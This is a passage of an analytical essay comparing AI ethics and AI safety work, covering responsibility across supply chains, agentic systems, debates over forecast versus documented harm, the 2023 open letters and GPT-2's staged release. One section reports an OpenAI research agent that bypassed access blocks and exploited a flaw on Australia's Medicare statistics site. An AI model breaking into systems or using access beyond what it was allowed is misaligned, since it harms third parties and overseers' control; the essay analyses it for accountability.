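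Widder and Nafus suggested three remedies. Companies could keep the modular division of labour but let each organisation add what it knows to a model card as the model passes between them. They could strengthen the links between organisations through contracts and by having customers routinely ask how suppliers trained their models. Or companies could abandon modularity and build software with the people who will use it. One team met weekly for 19 months with community health workers in North Carolina to make a patient intake form. That would be hard to do for a language model with millions of users.

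The study cannot show how common these attitudes are, because Widder and Nafus found their interviewees partly through existing contacts and recommendations. But an earlier study of industry, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), found much the same attitudes. Its respondents were committed to preventing harm but passed the main responsibility to their users. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another part of the chain.

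The customer at the end of the chain is not always well placed to take responsibility. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that suppliers may keep risks confidential or not know about them, and that some risks arise only when one company's software interacts with another's. It proposes leaving the main responsibility with the customer in regulated industries, but assigning some to suppliers according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

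### Agents whose makers still answer for them

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) tried to combine the two communities' accounts. Its 22 authors, one of them from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, presented it at FAccT, the practitioners' main conference. They agreed with practitioners that people and companies must answer for what AI systems do, and with safety researchers that developers do not fully control these systems.

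They did not try to draw a line between agents and tools. They listed four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person approving or carrying them out.
- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if somebody had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
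- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Someone using a search engine to compile a review of research must choose the search terms, read the papers and write the summary, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. A factory robot may run for months without an operator, but Chan and colleagues would not call it an agent, because it only does what it was built to do in a closed setting. A system does not have to be conscious or have moral duties to count as agentic.

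They discussed the objection that AI agency is a myth that hides human decisions and badly paid human labour. They shared the concern but concluded that people who assume software can never have agency will not notice when they are handing over their own. They also cited a survey about fictional robots in which respondents mostly held the developers morally responsible, which is further evidence against the premise that an artificial actor draws blame away from people.

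To explain how a company can be responsible for something it does not fully control, they compared it to an employer, which courts can hold liable for negligent hiring when an employee harms someone. The comparison helps because nobody thinks an employer escapes blame by showing that the employee made a decision. But it understates the developer's responsibility in one respect. A court can also punish the employee, while nobody can usefully sue a program, so the whole burden falls on the people around it.

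The comparison with an employer is less helpful for deciding which people are responsible. When one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it, any of them might be the employer. Chan and colleagues mention corporations, developers and regulators, and add that economic incentives and company culture also matter, but they do not propose a way to divide the responsibility.

Many of the harms they predicted were gradual and already familiar to practitioners. They cited evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. They also warned that recommendation systems that plan ahead have an incentive to change users' tastes if doing so makes users easier to keep engaged. A much more direct example occurred in 2026.

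### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare site, where it bypassed repeated access blocks, according to the AI Incident Database entry *Services Australia*. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a private account or password.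 It used this to read parts of internal program files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or login details.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier runs. The company was conducting the review because its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in a separate incident. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

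The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, blamed OpenAI, calling the breach "unacceptable" and telling the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). OpenAI conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

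The three questions have different answers here:

| | Part in causing the breach | Chance to prevent or limit it | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Found the flaw and used it | None that anyone could rely on | Cannot answer for anything |
| OpenAI | Set the task and ran the agent without the usual safeguards | Could have restricted or watched the agent, and warned Australia in August | Answers to Australia for the breach and the delay |
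| Services Australia | Ran a public website with a flaw in it | Could have found the flaw, and read its inbox sooner | Answers to Australians for the security of its website |

The table includes no malicious user. OpenAI wanted a report on medical spending, and a threat model limited to criminals and hostile states would not have covered the danger. Ordinary computer security could still have helped, since a server without the flaw would have resisted both the agent and a human hacker.

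Misapplication is a closer fit but still an awkward one, because it usually involves a system that cannot do the task, and this agent was, if anything, too capable. The test that separates misapplication from other kinds of misuse is to imagine that the system works perfectly. Here the result depends on what "works" means. An agent that was better at finding the data would have been worse for Australia, but one that also respected the limits on what it was allowed to read would have done no harm. The 2018 report left this kind of failure to technical safety research.

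The neutrality argument fails here because it depends on the user choosing the harmful act, and whoever typed the request presumably did not choose to hack a government. In any case, OpenAI was both maker and user, so shifting responsibility from one to the other would not have helped it.

The case also tests the worry that naming an artificial actor hides the people behind it. OpenAI's email began its description with "An OpenAI model identified a way", and the press used similar language about the company's agents. In its headline about the Hugging Face incident, Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* described an agent as hacking a start-up "by itself". Albanese still complained to Altman. This is only one case, and an easy one, because everybody knew which company owned the agent.

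Chan and colleagues' account fits best. OpenAI gave the agent a goal but apparently no instructions to break in anywhere. The agent acted directly on other people's servers, and when one source of data failed, it moved to another. Describing it as an agent is the simplest way to explain why a harmless request ended in a break-in. That description also makes the company's decision to run it without the usual safeguards look worse, because one should expect such a system to use unexpected methods.

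Responsibility would be harder to assign if a customer had been involved. If an Australian university had rented the same agent and asked the same question, the university would have set the task, but OpenAI would have known more about how the agent behaved and controlled most of its safeguards. By the standards of *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, OpenAI would still bear much of the responsibility, unless the university had ignored a clear warning or switched the safeguards off. If a third company had built the agent from a model with open weights, each of the three could have blamed the other two, much as the engineers in Widder and Nafus's interviews did.

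## Documented harm and forecast harm

Whether a developer deserves blame for a harm depends partly on whether anyone could have foreseen it, and the two communities had different standards for judging foreseeability. Data ethics practitioners mostly wanted a case where the harm had already happened, while safety researchers were willing to argue from trends and imagined scenarios. In 2023 this difference in method became a public dispute about whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from the harm AI is already doing.

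### A published case or a plausible scenario

DrivenData accepts proposals for new items on its ethics checklist, deon, only if they cite an example from an academic paper or the press in which neglecting the proposed principle led to concrete harm. An article about potential or hypothetical harm is not enough.

DrivenData wants evidence that a kind of harm is real before it asks every team to consider it. This rule covers only the default list, and teams can add items to their own copies. Teams must also work out how each kind of harm might arise from their own products. For example, the item on unintended uses and abuse requires them to imagine how people might misuse a model that nobody has used yet.

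Brundage and colleagues, in their 2018 report on malicious use, looked up to five years ahead and supported their forecasts with trends. In about five years, for example, the best image recognition systems had gone from labelling around 70% of test pictures correctly to 98%, above the human score of 95%. They also listed signs that AI would soon do well at a task: a perfect simulation of it exists, progress on it is quickly visible, there is plenty of data on people doing it well, and it needs no common sense. They admitted that much of robotics had changed far less. Researchers also tend to study tractable tasks, so rapid progress on popular tasks can make the whole field seem to advance faster than it does.

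None of this shows that anyone will commit a particular crime. The scenario of the cleaning robot with a bomb inside illustrates a threat that seemed technically plausible, but it includes no estimate of how likely the attack was.

Voice cloning illustrates the difference between the two standards. In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues warned that attackers could use synthetic speech to impersonate people. Anyone proposing an item on voice fraud for the deon checklist that month would have struggled to find a victim to cite. By 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe could cite thieves who had impersonated a chief executive on the telephone, and someone proposing the deon item could have used the same case.

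### Acting too late and raising false alarms

The court records of 7,000 real people are harder for a company to dismiss as science fiction than a hypothetical scenario. Published cases also protect against hype, because they provide evidence of what a product does rather than what its developer promises, and they keep attention on the victims. In an open letter hosted by Free Press, a group of experts wrote that they had themselves experienced discrimination by AI systems, harassment and government surveillance. They complained that they were still on the margins of consultations about new technology because they talked about present danger instead of science fiction.

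Proponents of forecasting argue that it is the only way to act before the first severe event. Waiting for a documented case of a terrorist starting a pandemic with AI's help would mean acting too late to prevent it. *Big bang, low bar* defends attention to extinction risk against a June 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its title refers to the principle that the more severe a possible harm is, the lower the bar should be for taking it seriously.

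As an invented example, suppose that faulty medical software kills 1,000 people a year, and that AI also creates a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that would kill 10 million. The disaster would kill an average of 10,000 people a year, so it deserves more attention than the software. If the chance is instead 0.001%, the average is 100 and the software deserves more attention. Published cases can't show which probability is right, because the disaster has not happened.

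The practitioners' standard therefore makes people more likely to act too late. It also favours harms that reporters can find. If software rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never learn why, and practitioners then have no article to cite.

The safety researchers' standard is prone to false alarms, and these are hard to correct because a forecaster can always reply that the event has not happened yet. Brundage and colleagues reduced this problem by limiting their forecast to a period that ended in February 2023. Many forecasts of extinction have no end date. A good story can also attract more attention than its probability justifies. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence are full of wonderful thought experiments, which make the subject easy to talk about, but that this does not mean the greatest risk lies there.

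### Systems that do not work

Forecasts of misuse usually assume that the AI works. In 2022 the computer scientist Deborah Raji and her colleagues argued that many deployed systems do not, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this. People debate whether a system is ethical or shares human values, and skip the question of whether it does its job or benefits anyone at all. Raji and her colleagues used case studies to sort the failures into four groups:

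- impossible tasks, which no software could do
- engineering failures, such as poor design or missing safety features
- failures that appear only after deployment
- communication failures, when a seller exaggerates or misrepresents what the product can do

Software marketed as able to identify criminals from photographs of their faces surely belongs under documented harm. Bender (2026) describes such products as a modern form of physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from the face.

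If much AI does not work, worrying about what criminals could do with powerful AI can seem misplaced. A government might do more good by enforcing ordinary rules on product safety and false advertising. In early 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission warned AI companies against making false claims about their products.

Functionality is still a problem for the models of 2026. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced Raji and her colleagues' taxonomy in its discussion of general-purpose AI, and noted that it is technically difficult to establish what such models can and cannot do. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) classified 125 confirmed failures that arose from "skills", packages of instructions that people add to AI agents. The skill implemented the task wrongly in 86 cases and was entirely unsuited to it in only two. These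 counts cover only confirmed failures, so they do not show how often skills fail.

But the best current models do much of what their makers promise. Language models helped the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study solve difficult biology problems, and the agent that attacked the Australian Medicare site was capable enough to break in. Bender points out that "AI" covers technologies as different as predicting the shapes of proteins, playing chess, recommending films and generating text. The failure of a program said to recognise criminals is therefore very weak evidence about a language model that finds flaws in software.

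An unreliable tool can also be dangerous. A fraudster who sends thousands of messages could get rich if 6% of them worked, even though no hospital would accept diagnostic software that was right only 6% of the time. Evidence that AI is too unreliable for legitimate use is therefore weak evidence that it is too unreliable for misuse. It is stronger evidence against forecasts of attacks in which every step has to succeed, such as making a virus in a laboratory.

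### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) mixed the concerns of both communities. It started with propaganda and job losses, then turned to nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The institute wanted new safety protocols that would make advanced systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. It also wanted outside audits, liability for harm and watermarks on synthetic media, which people could support without believing in superintelligence. The first footnote cited both "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

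The four listed "Stochastic Parrots" authors objected to the association in a reply, quoted by Fox Business, that complained of "fearmongering and AI hype". They thought it dangerous for people to distract themselves with a fantasy of either utopia or apocalypse. According to a summary by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, they wanted regulators to secure transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, who had led the work on model cards, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

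Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, similarly said that the focus on hypothetical risks distracted from the regulation and enforcement people needed immediately. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, accepted that somebody should think about the long term but said that "sci-fi worries" had "sucked up the oxygen". They called a pause a feel-good measure that drew attention away from harder questions, such as whether to tax AI companies to support artists. Kapoor later led the work on marginal risk.

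By 31 March, the Future of Life Institute had published its own answer, *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power deeply concerning, and pointed out that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. It wrote that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges".

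Many people who signed the pause letter were not mainly worried about extinction either. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned 37 signatories and summarised the answers for Communications of the ACM. Many of the 37 neither expected nor advocated a pause. All 37 thought companies were deploying advanced AI too fast, and they worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the influence of a small, homogeneous group of designers. Thirty-seven people cannot represent the more than 30,000 who signed, but their answers show that signing did not necessarily mean accepting one theory of how AI might end the world.

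The next warning was less ambiguous. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with more than 350 others, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The statement did not mention any present harm. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that governments and the industry should confront the risk of extinction while also dealing with immediate risks such as malicious use and misinformation.

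Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna responded in Scientific American by listing harms AI was already causing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. Unlike the extinction statement, their list could have met DrivenData's standard of evidence.

### The distraction argument

The complaint predated the letters, which made it famous. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call it the "distraction argument". They also describe a complaint from the other side, the "scoping argument", that engineers cannot do much with a demand for justice or inclusivity unless somebody turns it into a technical specification.

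Proponents of the distraction argument say that the public, lawmakers and funders have limited attention and money for AI, and that talk of catastrophe takes some of both away from present harms. They say AI companies benefit from this talk, because rules about future systems would not apply to their current products and because a product that might destroy humanity sounds impressive. They conclude that people should talk less about catastrophe.

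The premise that attention is limited is true of a single committee hearing, which lasts a few hours. It is less convincing over several years, since total attention to AI can grow, as it did after the release of ChatGPT. Worry about one AI problem may also increase worry about another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that it usually does.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, agree that attention is not always zero-sum but concede some trade-offs. Removing biased and toxic text from training data may be urgent for someone concerned with present harm but useless for someone concerned with extinction.

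They also examined how companies might gain, and found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. They also noted that companies in dangerous industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down risks. Frightening lawmakers about their own products would be unlikely to help companies avoid regulation. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not entirely neutral.

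Their reply is stronger against the claim that companies spread this fear deliberately than against the claim that they benefit from it, since a company can profit from a fear it did nothing to spread. But companies can also gain by dismissing the fear. No leader from Meta had signed the extinction statement when the Center for AI Safety announced it, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made a version of the distraction argument when he said that current problems deserved people's full attention. Meta published the weights of its language models, which strict rules against catastrophic misuse could have made much harder. So knowing that some company benefits from an argument does little to show whether the argument is right.

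The conclusion also assumes, though critics often leave this unstated, that catastrophe is too unlikely to deserve the attention it gets. Distracting people from other work can be justified if the danger is real, as when a fire alarm interrupts everyone in a building that is on fire.

### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, randomly assigning participants to read five short news items about AI as a threat to human existence, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the items from real news in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

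In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each of several outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi thought this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how much it would matter, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment, and about capability, likelihood and impact in the third. The table shows how the existential items affected ratings of *immediate* harms. If the distraction argument is right, these numbers should be negative.

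| Experiment | Participants | Capability (1 to 5) | Likelihood (1 to 10) | Impact (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | – | – |
| May 2024 | 3,000, half in the US and half in the UK | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers is negative. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple testing (adjusted p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the third experiment is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points in perceived impact to a rise of about 0.4. It deserves more weight than the second because its participants rated every statement about each kind of harm, while those in the second rated only one. The existential items made people think AI more capable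 of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, so participants had evidently absorbed them.

People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern about AI more than messages about extinction did. They conclude that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. If so, talk of extinction does little to distract from present harms, and safety campaigners have a practical reason to talk about those harms themselves.

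The experiments have an important weakness as a test of limited attention, because a participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose. Five items in a single sitting are also very different from months of news coverage, and paid participants in online surveys may read more carefully than other people. The experiments show at most that reading about extinction does not immediately make people much less worried about discrimination or misinformation. They do not measure effects on laws or budgets.

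### Laws and grants

Evidence about institutions is much patchier. Swoboda and colleagues point to the Biden administration's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, which covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. He worried about the burden on companies and argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive.

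According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The immediate security risks it had in mind were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. Safety researchers had been warning about most of these since 2018, so "immediate" harm does not always mean the harm that data ethics practitioners cared about most.

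The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk concerned extreme risks, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate more on warming than on local air pollution. That is reasonable, but the summit still fits the critics' complaint, which was about who gets invited and what ministers hear.

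Funders do not seem to have stopped supporting organisations that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million to work of this kind. But grants can take months to arrange, so some of these may have been under way before the letters appeared.

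None of this evidence shows what would have happened without talk of extinction. Laws and grants for present harms increased alongside that talk, but they might have increased faster without it. Interest in AI as a whole was also rising, and there is no comparison country where ChatGPT appeared but the letters did not. Myers West's complaint was partly about enforcement, which a list of new laws does not measure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, takes much the same view, that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple effect on individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' priorities.

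Häggström (2026), in *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, argues that the supposed competition for a fixed pool of attention rests mostly on misunderstandings. If there must be a conflict, he would prefer the two fields to join forces against "accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster. Some people on both sides were already willing. In 2023 Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, wrote that her multidisciplinary working group agreed that present harms and uncertain future ones both needed urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

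Häggström is probably right about attention, but correcting that misunderstanding would not end the disagreement. People who think the chance of extinction is negligible will consider money spent on preventing it wasted, even if none of that money would have gone to present harms, while those who put the chance at one in ten will think the world spends far too little. Both groups could still support the same outside audits and liability rules.

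## Release decisions from GPT-2 to open weights

A developer deciding whether to publish a new model cannot wait for documented misuse, because nobody outside the company has used the model yet. OpenAI made the best-known decision of this kind in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 and withheld most of it. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision. Many machine-learning researchers saw it as a bid for publicity that would make OpenAI's work harder to check.

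### Four releases in nine months

GPT-2 is a language model with 1.5 billion weights, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style for several paragraphs. It made odd mistakes, such as describing fires under water, and even on popular subjects only about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed good uses, including writing assistants and translation, and four malicious ones: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and producing spam and phishing messages.

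On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2, code for generating text, and a small version of the model with less than a tenth of the weights. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI knew some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped the delay would limit how many organisations did so at first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences. It also said it was not sure the decision was right.

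The February announcement gave no date for publishing the rest. In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing smaller versions of a model first and larger ones after watching for harm.

| Month of 2019 | Weights | OpenAI's main grounds for the release |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar, and the risk of misuse was well below that of the full model |
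| August | 774 million | OpenAI had found several good uses and no malicious ones |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found it only slightly more credible than the August version, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much work a human would still have to do, how soon others would publish a copy, and how much demand there was for good uses. It said it remained uncertain about some of these. The list resembles a threat model more than a model card, since most of it concerns what an attacker could do with and without the release.

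### What OpenAI's partners found

OpenAI gave its partners early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed news articles written by GPT-2. A person picked out some of the better articles, as a propagandist would. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group judged these articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*.

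On a ten-point credibility scale, the May version of GPT-2 scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small gain over the August version, 0.19 points, as a reason to publish the full model. That gain was small only because OpenAI had already published the August version. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May version, more than four times that gain.

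A propagandist would also gain less than the credibility of generated text suggests. *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) found that readers mostly could not tell GPT-2's text from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their views on policy. Brundage, who had led the 2018 report on malicious use, was by then at OpenAI, so the research was not fully independent. The finding is reassuring about persuasion, but less so about attempts to drown out a discussion, which do not require changing anyone's mind.

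The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and generated synthetic propaganda for all four ideologies. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not that any group wanted to or that the results would be better than what extremists already write themselves.

Researchers at the University of Texas studied how to detect GPT-2's text, and OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI thought a website would need a detector that was at least 99.9% accurate. To see why, suppose that GPT-2 writes 10,000 of a website's million daily posts, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of GPT-2's posts and 95% of people's posts. It would catch 9,500 posts from GPT-2 but also flag 49,500 written by people. Only 16% of the flagged posts would be from GPT-2, compared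 with 91% if the detector were 99.9% accurate.

A group at the University of Oregon worked on bias tests, and OpenAI ran its own checks for gender, racial and religious bias, which it used in the model card published with GPT-2. The release therefore combined the data ethics practitioners' form of documentation, the model card, with the safety community's practice of delaying release.

By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

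### Two attempts at a copy

In 2019, Connor Leahy, then 24, trained a model the same size as the full GPT-2, using computing power that Google gives researchers for free. He announced that he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, explained his reasons at length and invited people to argue with him. An hour's conversation with OpenAI did not persuade him, but he decided to keep the model private after further discussions, including one with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

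Leahy's copy of GPT-2 was poor. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. In *Addendum*, he guessed that it was less dangerous than the smallest version OpenAI had published. He still refused to release it, partly because somebody could have used it as a shortcut to a better model, and partly because releasing it would have undermined his message. He wanted developers to be in the habit of cooperating before anyone copied something dangerous.

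Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI and started Conjecture, an AI alignment company, according to Improve the News Foundation's *Connor Leahy*. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, whose weights anyone can download, is 13 times the size of the model he had decided not to publish.

In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their copy of GPT-2 to show that holding the model back was futile. *OpenGPT-2* reports that the two had no experience with language models and adapted the public code of Grover, the University of Washington's fake news generator. Google donated the computing time, worth about $50,000. Their model did about as well as GPT-2 on most tests.

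They argued that defenders needed such models too. *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, the paper on Grover, had found that Grover could identify its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. Their release meant OpenAI had delayed public access to a model of this quality by only about six months.

### The arguments over GPT-2

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning education group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind language models and had been warning about their misuse for some time. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, he estimated that copying the model would cost up to about $100,000, allowing for trial and error, or around $20,000 for somebody willing to wait ten months.

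Howard thought the delay was useful because it gave people a couple of months to prepare, much as a software company gets time to fix a flaw before the public hears of it. But a foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford $100,000, while small organisations that might build defences could not. He concluded that both choices sounded bad and that he did not know which was right.

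His dilemma depends on which attackers matter most. Withholding the model mainly hurts the defenders if the attackers are governments, but $100,000 is a serious obstacle for petty fraudsters and harassers. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis suggests that a finished model helps these smaller attackers most.

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an article on each side of the GPT-2 debate. Hugh Zhang, one of its editors, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs. Knowing about a virus does not protect anyone from it, he argued, so society has to restrict access. But deception works badly on people who expect it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew it was possible, whereas Photoshop, in Zhang's view,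 has done little damage because everybody knows about it. Zhang also worried that other laboratories would follow OpenAI and end a culture of sharing that had made AI research fast and easy to check. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had set a release date.

The Photoshop argument works for propaganda but not for all deceptive media, because a faked sexual image can humiliate its victim even when every viewer knows it is fake.

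Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that text differs from photographs because people use words for most of what they tell one another. He was less worried about a single convincing article than about astroturfing, or faking public support. Somebody had flooded an American regulator with comments against net neutrality, but people noticed because the comments were so alike. GPT-2 could have made each one different. Websites could respond by ending anonymity, and users could trust only people they knew, but either change would spoil much of what is good about the internet.

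Zelikman expected a copy to appear within months whatever OpenAI did. He supported the decision anyway, because he wanted researchers to practise on a case where mistakes would do little harm.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2, but thought OpenAI had handled the decision badly. OpenAI had shown the model to a few journalists before the announcement, but not to academics, and one headline told readers to brace for the "robot apocalypse". OpenAI published only a list of bullet points about the dangers, which outsiders could not test. The foundation also rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure, because nobody could fix society's vulnerability to fake text and OpenAI had not promised to publish at all.

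OpenAI addressed some of these complaints during the year by working with universities and eventually publishing the full model, but it still withheld the training data and training code. Peter Eckersley, who had represented the foundation at the 2017 Oxford workshop and had since moved to the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, called the staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought that it had achieved little in this case, because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. Both spoke to MIT Technology Review for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

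### Clark's second thoughts

Jack Clark, who had helped write the announcement, reconsidered it five years later in his newsletter, *Import AI*. He wrote that every malicious use on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems and with less serious effects than he had expected. The most disruptive use was probably one OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade content to make money. He and his colleagues had imagined what an evil version of OpenAI might do, but most people who misuse AI are far less skilled, so misuse grew when companies built simple interfaces.

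Clark also regretted that OpenAI had run so few experiments before making its claims. He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led to more copies than publishing it would have, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The cost of training such a model had fallen from perhaps $50,000 to about $250, and he thought no release policy could remain effective after such a drop.

The lack of recorded misuse in 2019 does not prove that OpenAI's fears were foolish or that its caution worked. When OpenAI reported its findings in November, a full-size copy had been public for less than three months. The most successful fake text goes unnoticed, and OpenAI could not monitor people who ran the smaller versions on their own computers.

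The episode is better evidence about cooperation between laboratories. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, which had worked on Grover, adopted similar staged releases, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. However, Nvidia had trained a model five times as large by August, and others had published models larger than GPT-2 by November. Still, several developers were willing to hold back without a law requiring it, at least for a few months. The episode does not show whether they would do so for years with a product worth billions.

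### Refusing a customer

Data ethics practitioners usually released the full model with a model card. When they or their employers refused something, they more often refused to make a sale than to release a model.

In April 2019 Reuters reported that Microsoft had turned down a California police agency that wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped. Microsoft thought the software would wrongly flag too many women and people from ethnic minorities. It agreed to supply an American prison, where it thought the use would be more limited. Both customers would have received similar technology, so withholding it from everyone would have ignored the difference in how they planned to use it.

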